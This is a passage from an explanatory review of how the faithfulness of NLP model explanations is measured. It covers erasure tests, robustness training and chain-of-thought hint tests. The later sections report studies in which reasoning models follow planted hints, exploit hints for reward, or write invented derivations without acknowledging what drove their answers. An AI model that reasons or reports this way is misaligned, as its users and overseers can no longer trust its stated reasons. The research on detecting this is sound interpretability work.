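A developer does not need erasure with a word-selecting model like the one Ju and colleagues built, in which the predictor sees only the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs. HardKuma trains the selector and the predictor together. FRESH takes the words that an attribution method ranks highest for an ordinary BERT and trains a second BERT on only those words.

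As expected, HardKuma and FRESH both usually lost accuracy on new domains, but so did models that read the full text. HardKuma's performance was not significantly different from that of a comparable full-text model in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of the 12, and only when scaled attention or DeepLift chose the words.

These results are encouraging, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models perform equally well, especially with only five training runs per model. HardKuma's full-text counterpart was also easier to match because it was an older type of network than BERT. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, that network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives each label equal weight) of 41.0, compared with 47.2 for HardKuma and 91.0 for BERT. There were also clear failures, such as FRESH with scaled attention,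 which scored 59.3 when trained on Yelp and tested on SST, while BERT with the full text scored 86.8.

That failure is a problem for the erasure scores, because scaled attention had the highest sufficiency of all five methods on that pair. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether sufficiency or comprehensiveness could predict which attribution method would work best in FRESH. The correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only four of the 36 were statistically significant. Each correlation compared only a handful of methods, so the check could easily have missed a real link, but it gives no grounds for using the scores to predict the best method.

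Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict. DeepLift had worse sufficiency than gradient × input, yet a FRESH predictor trained on DeepLift's words reproduced the full-text model's labels better. On the later Yelp reviews it matched them about 80% of the time, against 55% with the words from gradient × input. They concluded that sufficiency can't be trusted under shifts over time, and may not be reliable without them either. However, FRESH's predictor has been trained on fragments of text and the model in a sufficiency test has not, so a fragment may contain plenty of evidence that the original model hasn't learned to use.

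Showing the predictor only the rationale also doesn't guarantee that the rationale explains the decision. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that picks out a full stop whenever the label will be positive and a comma whenever it will be negative. The predictor does rely on the punctuation, but the selector has already made the decision, and the rationale doesn't show how.

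### The erased text is unfamiliar too

The broken text that makes leave-one-out unreliable is a bigger problem for these tests, which can erase most of a review. The probability may drop because the erased words were important, or because the model handles the remaining text poorly.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the size of the drop may have little to do with what the model learned from its data, even though erasing the words undoubtedly caused the drop in that particular trained model. Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure how much a word matters, researchers replace it with a special mask token. The model never saw that token during its sentiment training, so its output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors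 such as the random seed.

Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.50, the importance of "superb" is 0.45. A model trained with another seed might give the mask token 0.90, and the importance would be 0.05, even though both models learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned.

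The loss of accuracy depends on how researchers erase the words. Hase and colleagues used five methods to remove the same random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten training runs for each model and dataset. Replacing words with the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to them, reduced accuracy least. On film-review snippets, replacing them with zeros reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. This matters for the normalised scores, which all depend on the model's output for an input made entirely of zeros.

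On a new domain the two problems combine, because the full text is already unfamiliar and erasing words makes it more so. A random baseline helps, since erasing random words also damages the text, but it corrects for the damage only if erasing the highlighted words is about as disruptive. Erasing "superb" and "happily" may change a model's output more, or less, than erasing "the" and "plot", for reasons unrelated to the words' importance.

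### Making erased text familiar

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on erased text. They add a copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens erased at random, and give the copy the original label. This doubles the number of texts in each training batch. It made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on erased text, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

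Many explanation scores got worse after the model was trained on text with words erased. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 52 to 36 on a 100-point scale. Hase and colleagues see this as a sign that the old scores were inflated, because it's easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme when the model has never trained on erased text.

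*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of a given set of changes to the input, and only if the model was trained on changes of that kind.

The main drawback is that the model must be retrained, so a bank that wants to check the explanations of a classifier already in use would end up checking a different classifier. Retraining may also help less under distribution shift, since training on erased film reviews doesn't necessarily prepare a model for erased pantry reviews.

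Other methods also rely on extra training. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked words from the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. ROAR scores explanations only in aggregate, and again the new model isn't the one being explained. Chrysostomou and Aletras left it out because they wanted to test models on new domains without retraining, and Zhao and colleagues left it out because it takes too much computing. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and measures how well it recovers the label from the rationale. This training makes masked texts familiar to the evaluator, but it may rely on different words than the original model does.

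Hsia and colleagues showed how easily someone could raise a faithfulness score by exploiting the unfamiliarity of erased text. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, rationales and texts with the rationale removed. Their system sent complete texts to an ordinary BERT classifier, and set the confidence in the original label to zero when the detector recognised a text with the rationale removed. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. The score for random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the detector.

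Slack and colleagues had used a similar detector to make explanations hide a bias, but here the explanations stay the same and only their measured faithfulness changes. EVAL-X doesn't prevent this, because Hsia and colleagues also got optimal scores on it with selectors that simply encode the label. A buyer who can't inspect a supplier's model therefore shouldn't treat a high score as proof that the explanations are faithful.

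### Different models have different limits

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, identify a problem that would remain even if text with words erased were familiar to the model. They compare two toy models that add up the contributions of four words, which are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Erasing the words one by one, from most to least important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the second gets a higher comprehensiveness score because its model relies on fewer words.

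Normalising by the empty input doesn't help, because both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 as the words disappear. Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest scores that any order of erasure could produce for a given model and text, and calculate

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

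Both toy explanations then have a comprehensiveness of 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model.

In tests with twelve models, the correction often changed which model's explanations looked most faithful but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies whose conclusions may be misleading, including those by Chrysostomou and Aletras and by Hase and colleagues. The most secure out-of-domain finding is that scaled attention beat the other methods on each dataset. Comparisons of a model's scores across two datasets are less secure because the limits also vary from text to text.

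The correction requires many more runs of the model. An ordinary AOPC score for a text of $N$ words takes about $N$ runs, but finding the exact limits means trying all $N!$ orders, or 3.6 million for ten words. A faster version keeps only the $B$ most promising orders at each step and takes about $BN^2$ runs. With $B = 5$, a text of 100 words needs 50,000 runs instead of 100, which took BERT about a minute on a powerful graphics processor. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. For AG News, $B$ had to be 1,000, so a typical item of 37 words would need about 1.4 million runs.

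Normalized AOPC also doesn't make erased text more familiar to the model. It could even worsen the problem, since searching for the most extreme scores may favour the fragments on which the model's outputs are most erratic.

### Erasure tests on large language models

Recent tests on LLMs often use soft erasure, which erases each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score, rather than deleting the top-ranked words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in an earlier version of this test. When the test measures sufficiency, a method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the LLM's output changes less. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better sufficiency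 result, 0.132 to 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share of words to keep on average. Every method then keeps the same amount of text. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, all the attribution methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat some of the methods for each model. The methods' advantage over random scores appeared only when the sufficiency test kept more than about half of the words, or the comprehensiveness test removed more than about half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because LLMs need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods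 put the most important words in the wrong order. Their test doesn't involve a change of domain, and they acknowledge that texts with erased words may still differ from natural input.

Other recent work on LLMs should also control for these problems. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to study how removing attention layers from an LLM affects the faithfulness of its explanations. Removing layers produces a different model, and Edin and colleagues recommend normalising when comparing different models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes normalised deletion curves in its tests of six LLMs, but on only seven prompts, which is too few to establish how a method behaves on unfamiliar text in general.

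Longer answers also make faithfulness harder to measure, because LLMs can fill in missing information from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the sentences that an attribution method selected from the prompt and has the LLM write again. Another model then checks whether the new text still supports the original statement. The LLM can still write something plausible without the removed sentences, which limited how much removing them could change the result for every attribution method.

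What an LLM learned in training could distort a comparison of faithfulness between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If a prompt about a famous physicist loses the sentence that gives her birthplace, the LLM may supply the birthplace anyway. It can't do that for someone who doesn't appear in its training data, so removing the sentence has a larger effect and comprehensiveness rises, even if the attribution picked out the right sentence both times. Removing random sentences from both prompts wouldn't fully correct for this, because most of them have nothing to do with the birthplace. A better check would be to remove everything except the question and see whether the LLM still answers correctly.

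## Does training for robustness improve explanations?

An explanation can be unstable because a small edit to the input changes which cue the model relies on. Training a more robust model might therefore improve its explanations even if the explanation method stays the same. The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2024 and used models with at most 774 million parameters, so they don't measure how current LLMs behave.

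### Why it might work, and why it might not

Many attribution methods use the gradient, written $\nabla f(x)$ in this approximation of the output $f$ after a small change $\delta$ to the word representations:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

If a model's output is jagged around a text, a tiny change to the input can greatly change the gradient, and so can change any attribution based on it. Training that smooths the output should make gradients less erratic. It should also help LIME and leave-one-out, which depend on the model's outputs for versions of the text with words removed.

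Robustness training might also reduce a model's use of shortcuts. A film-review classifier that stops using the director's name has to rely on what the reviewer thought of the film, so the reasons in a faithful explanation will be better.

Neither argument is watertight. Making the gradient smaller doesn't fix its direction, so a small edit can still swap two words with similar scores.

A smooth model can still rely on a spurious cue. Suppose a film-review classifier uses only the director's name. Typos and synonyms elsewhere in the review don't change its label, and its attribution always faithfully highlights the name. It would do well on many tests of robustness and explanation, but it would mislabel a negative review of a film by a director whose work is usually praised. Training against synonym attacks could encourage this reliance, because names have no synonyms to substitute.

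### REGEX

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced REGEX, a training method that combines a robustness component with an explanation-guided one.

The robustness component adds two penalties to the usual penalty for wrong labels. Virtual adversarial training searches for the small change to the word representations that moves the output most, and penalises the movement. A gradient penalty discourages the model from being steep around its training texts. In symbols, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty and $\theta$ stands for the model's own numbers, these are

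$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\delta}\, \ell\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gradient}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2 + \lVert\theta\rVert_2$$

The explanation-guided component works in three steps.

1. Integrated Gradients scores each token's contribution to the correct label.
2. The program masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, which gives a second version of the text, $\tilde{x}$.
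3. A further penalty pulls the model's attention towards the scores on both versions: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = D(\mathrm{att}(x); \mathrm{IG}(x)) + D(\mathrm{att}(\tilde{x}); \mathrm{IG}(x))$, where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions.

The model learns from a weighted sum of all four penalties. Training takes 2.1 times as long, but the finished model is no slower to use.

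Li and colleagues repeated Chrysostomou and Aletras's out-of-domain experiment with the same six datasets, five attribution methods and normalised erasure scores. The table shows how sufficiency changed from ordinary training to REGEX for some pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scaled attention | Random words | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.38 |
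| SST | Yelp | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.43 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.34 → 0.82 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Music | Instruments | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.15 |

The best evidence for REGEX comes from the film and Yelp reviews. On all nine in-domain and out-of-domain pairs of these three datasets, the margins of scaled attention and DeepLift over random words grew for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

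The results on Amazon reviews are less convincing. The sufficiency of random words rose steeply there, which suggests that the model had become less sensitive to missing words. Such a model gives the same label to almost any fragment of a review, so every explanation looks more sufficient. Its predictions should also change less when an explanation's words are removed, and comprehensiveness did fall for several methods. For the model trained and tested on pantry goods, the comprehensiveness of plain attention fell from 0.31 to 0.14, just below the 0.15 for random words.

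REGEX also produces a different model, and Edin and colleagues showed that erasure scores from different models have different limits. A separate test with FRESH, whose predictor learns from the highlighted words alone, avoids that problem. When FRESH was trained on Yelp and tested on SST, taking the words from a REGEX model raised its F1 score with scaled attention from 59.3 to 82.0, not far below that of an ordinary BERT with the full text. With plain attention, the score fell from 69.8 to 58.1. So REGEX can make a highlight much more useful, but only with some attribution methods.

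Explanations also became more consistent between training runs. Li and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the top 25% of tokens in their explanations. The average overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.49, so about half of the tokens in the combined list were still not shared.

### Which part of REGEX did the work

Li and colleagues removed the components one at a time and retrained on SST to separate their effects. The table gives margins over random words, calculated from their scores, sufficiency first, then comprehensiveness.

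| Training | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.06 |
| Explanation-guided only | 0.16, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Explanation-guided and gradient penalty | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Explanation-guided and virtual adversarial training | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Both robustness penalties only | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.28 |
| REGEX | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.30 |

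The two robustness penalties produced most of the gain without explanation-guided training, which achieved almost nothing by itself. Virtual adversarial training seems to have contributed more than the gradient penalty, which is consistent with the concern that making a gradient smaller does not necessarily make it more stable. DeepLift improved much only when the model was trained with both.

Li and colleagues were puzzled that raw sufficiency scores were often lower after training with one robustness penalty than with neither. They suggested random variation or the model's unfamiliarity with erased text as possible reasons. The scores for random words fell as well, so subtracting that baseline leaves much less to explain. But these results come from a single dataset, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

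The explanation-guided component may have a different use, improving the model's performance. The F1 score on full texts was 89.7 with the component and 85.2 without it, and the score without it varied a lot between runs.

It's also unclear how robust the REGEX models were. Li and colleagues used a mild attack on 400 film reviews, changing names and expanding or contracting phrases. It flipped 12 of the REGEX model's labels, compared with 45 of the ordinary model's. The REGEX model was also slightly less accurate on the unaltered reviews (93.0% against 96.0%).

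### Training on adversarial texts

REGEX nudges the numbers that represent words, whereas the plainest form of adversarial training alters the texts themselves. During training, a program searches for altered texts that fool the model and adds them to the training data with their original labels. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) makes this faster with an attack called A2T. Like TextFooler, A2T replaces words with near-synonyms, but it decides which words to replace first by ranking them by gradient in one pass instead of deleting each in turn. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took about 6,000 seconds, compared with 17,000 for TextFooler. Before each round of training, A2T attacks the current model until it has produced altered texts equal to 20% of the training set.

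The trained models resisted A2T much better, but other attacks only somewhat better. For BERT on full-length film reviews, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, while TextFooler's fell from 85.0% to 66.0%. On Yelp reviews, however, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the trained model than against the ordinary one.

To measure the effect on explanations, Yoo and Qi calculated a form of comprehensiveness for LIME, erasing its ten top-ranked words one after another.

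| Model and training | Full film reviews | Film-review snippets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, blank-filling attack | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score every time, but only the gain on full film reviews was large. Training with a variant that takes replacements from a blank-filling model lowered BERT's score on two of the three datasets. Yoo and Qi point out that blank-filling often changes a text's meaning, so this variant may have trained the model on wrong labels.

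RoBERTa's scores are too strange to support any conclusion. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. But TextFooler flipped RoBERTa's label on 94.4% of the snippets by replacing words, so its output depends on particular words. If deleting the ten words LIME ranked highest leaves RoBERTa's confidence almost unchanged, either LIME picked the wrong words or the measurement was faulty. The test also had no random baseline, which makes even the BERT results hard to interpret.

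Later work on word-selecting models found no such benefit. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words that change a model's rationale but not its label. In one example, inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review left the label correct but made the rationale obviously wrong. They then trained one type of word-selecting model on adversarial texts to protect its labels, and attacked its rationales again. On two datasets the training brought no significant improvement, and in one case the attack damaged the rationales more than before.

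When the rationale changes in these models, the cue they use has changed too. Adversarial training rewards a model for keeping the right label, which the model can do by switching to another cue that happens to work. The search for harmful strings also had full access to the model, so it was a severe test.

### Do rationales make a model more robust?

Explanations could also improve robustness. A model that has to select its evidence before it predicts might leave out text added to mislead it. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) compared two models that select words or sentences, VIB and SPECTRA, with a BERT model that reads the whole text. They inserted one misleading sentence, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review, at the start or end of each text. The correct label stayed the same. The table shows performance before and after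 the attack.

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Judging answers about a passage | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

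Chen and colleagues compare how far scores fell under attack. The selecting models' scores fell less on four of the five tasks, but those models often started with lower scores. Their advantage in the score under attack is large only for beer reviews, and moderate for VIB at checking claims. SPECTRA scored slightly worse than the full-text model at checking claims under attack, even though its score fell less.

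The hotel reviews show why selection can backfire. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the inserted sentences described something else, such as a car. VIB selected the adjective describing the car 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and about half the time when it was "old" or "new". The selector had learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described, so it passed the misleading word to the predictor and left out much of the text that might have countered it.

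The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On the task of finding answers in a passage, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came at the end, but to 40.9 when it came at the beginning.

Training the selector on evidence that people had marked did not help. It chose both the right evidence and the misleading sentence more often, and the falls were larger on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the selector for choosing them. On the claim-checking task, this cut the fall for VIB trained on human evidence from 8.8 points to 3.9.

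A gentler approach lets the model read everything but trains its attributions to resemble human highlighting. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, studied this technique, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat{r}, \dot{r})$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the model's attribution, $\dot{r}$ marks the words that people consider important, $\Phi$ measures the mismatch and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They tested the models on new datasets, on contrast sets and on simple template sentences like those in CheckList. Across two tasks and six datasets, the extra term made little difference in-domain but could bring large gains out-of-domain. It helped even when people had highlighted only a few of the training texts, or when a general word list replaced their highlighting. For a given amount of annotators' time, highlighting improved out-of-domain performance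 more than labelling extra texts did.

Training a model to match its attributions to human highlighting could make its explanations more plausible while the model keeps using the same shortcut, much as Pruthi and colleagues changed attention weights without changing what the model used. The better out-of-domain results suggest that at least some models did change which cues they relied on, but don't show that the attributions became more faithful.

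Training models to write reasons had more mixed effects. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples to output a label followed by a free-text justification. They tested the models partly on questions where cue words like "cat" point to the wrong label. Learning to write justifications tended to improve robustness when training data was scarce and reduce it when data was plentiful, though the results varied with the task and model. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. Because the models wrote the justification after the label, they could not use it to work out the label, and any benefit had to come from what they learned in training. This makes the study a poor test of reasoning written before the answer.

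### A robust explainer for an unchanged model

All of these methods change the model. A bank that buys a classifier from a supplier can't retrain it, but can still look for an explanation that stays accurate when its customers change. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) introduces a method for this called ROPE. Its explanation is a simple model, such as a short set of rules, that imitates the original. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same output.

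An explanation can have high fidelity to a model on familiar data by coincidence. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in that data, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. Their outputs will agree on that data, but they can disagree on new data where the two features vary separately.

ROPE therefore looks for the explanation whose worst error, over a set of possible shifts, is as small as possible:

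$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\left[\ell\left(E(x), B(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the original model, $E$ is a candidate explanation, $\ell$ measures their disagreement and $p_\delta$ is the original data shifted by $\delta$. The set $\Delta$ contains small changes concentrated on a few features. Finding the worst shift exactly is hard, so ROPE minimises an upper bound:

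$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell\left(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta)\right)\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\left(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

The error on the left is measured with one shift applied to every case, while the error on the right uses the worst shift for each case and so is at least as large. An explanation with low error on the right therefore also has low error on the left.

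Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations from one group of people and tested them on another, using defendants from different states, pupils from different school districts and patients from different counties. For the defendants, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.64 and SHAP's from 0.76 to 0.66, while the best version of ROPE fell only from 0.82 to 0.77. A version of ROPE with a single simple formula fell even less, from 0.61 to 0.59, but its fidelity was lower than LIME's and SHAP's on both groups, and a small fall can come from a low start, as with the selecting models.

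ROPE was also tested on models whose formulas were known. When the explanation came from shifted data, ROPE's formula was closer to the true one than LIME's or SHAP's. This is better evidence than fidelity alone, because an explanation can match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model computes them.

These experiments used tables of numbers and categories. Adapting the method to text would mean replacing the numerical shifts with a set of permitted edits, and any edit outside that set could still break the explanation. ROPE also doesn't fix the model's faults, so if the bank's classifier relies on a shortcut, ROPE can at best reveal it.

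## Does a model's written reasoning match its answer under pressure?

Current LLMs often write out a chain of thought before they answer, and many people take it as the reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the claims in 1,000 papers on chains of thought. About 22% of the papers relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. That reliance is a mistake if the reasoning leaves out what determined the answer. Such omissions should be easiest to find when something such as a misleading cue in the prompt or a user's repeated objections pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

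### The hint test

The hint test adds a cue to a question, then checks whether the answer follows the cue and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test in four steps.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer, $a_{\text{base}}$.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the target, $a_{\text{target}}$. Add a hint that points to it, ask again and record the new answer, $a_{\text{hint}}$.
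3. Count the hint as influential only if $a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}}$ and $a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}}$.
4. In the influenced cases, have another LLM judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The result is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

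This rate leaves out all cases where the model didn't follow the hint, so it doesn't measure how often readers will be misled. Suppose one model follows 400 of 1,000 hints and acknowledges 300 of those 400, while another follows 40 and acknowledges 10. The first model has the better rate, 75% compared with 25%, but it gives 100 wrong answers without mentioning the hint, while the second gives 30.

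Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options for the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

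In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Young notes that unfaithful chains of thought in that study tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. Young also notes that when models learned during training to exploit hints for a reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

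The hint test uses only the model's text, but Barez and colleagues describe a case that also has evidence from inside the model. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 using some invented arithmetic. An analysis of its internal calculations indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

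### Twelve open-weight models

Young tested 12 reasoning models with published weights, the largest with 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five hints that added text to the prompt changed the model's answer to the one they suggested in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total.

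Two procedures then classified the same 10,276 cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other LLMs.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
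|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rates were 69.7% and 82.6%. The professor's opinion had the highest rate under the word search but the second-lowest under the other procedure. A likely reason is that the word search counted any mention of the professor, even if the model then presented the answer as its own conclusion.

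Rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think each have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. It also depends on whether the hints are helpful or harmful. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

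Some models may also have switched to the target by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the results don't show directly how often this happened. The sixth hint gives a rough idea, because it only moved the target to the top of the list of options. Of 5,976 runs with that hint, 186 (3.1%) ended in a switch to the target. Most of the other hints had thousands of switches, but the consistency hint had only 650. If 186 of those were unacknowledged chance switches, excluding them would raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

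A separate keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a final answer is usually a summary that omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer often cannot tell that a hint affected it.

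### What the hint test misses

The test can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection has some merit when a hint only prompts the model to check one option first and the model then finds good reasons to choose it. It is weaker for Young's experiment, where the hinted answer was always wrong and no sound argument could lead to it.

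Reasoning can also pass the test without being faithful. A model might write that the professor's view "confirms" its calculation when it had made up the calculation to fit the view. A word search would count this as a success because the text mentions the hint, even though it misdescribes the hint's effect.

The test's biggest limitation is that it finds only influences that a researcher thought to plant. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one route did ordinary addition while another used something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the table. Models also correct mistakes silently. One may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the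 correct value, 13, when adding up the sides, without noting the change. A reader can spot that change by checking the steps, but the model's explanation of the addition looked consistent.

Training can also be a hidden influence on a model's answers. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what the models had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim accurately for 66.7% of the contradicting documents, 32.3 percentage points less often than for the agreeing ones. Reasoning first did not solve the problem, and with Llama 3.1 70B it reduced accurate summaries of contradicting documents from 69.6% to 54.3%. GPT-4o's most common failure was to write about the document's structure or style in its reasoning, without mentioning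 whether the claim was true, and then alter the claim in the summary.

### Harder and less familiar questions

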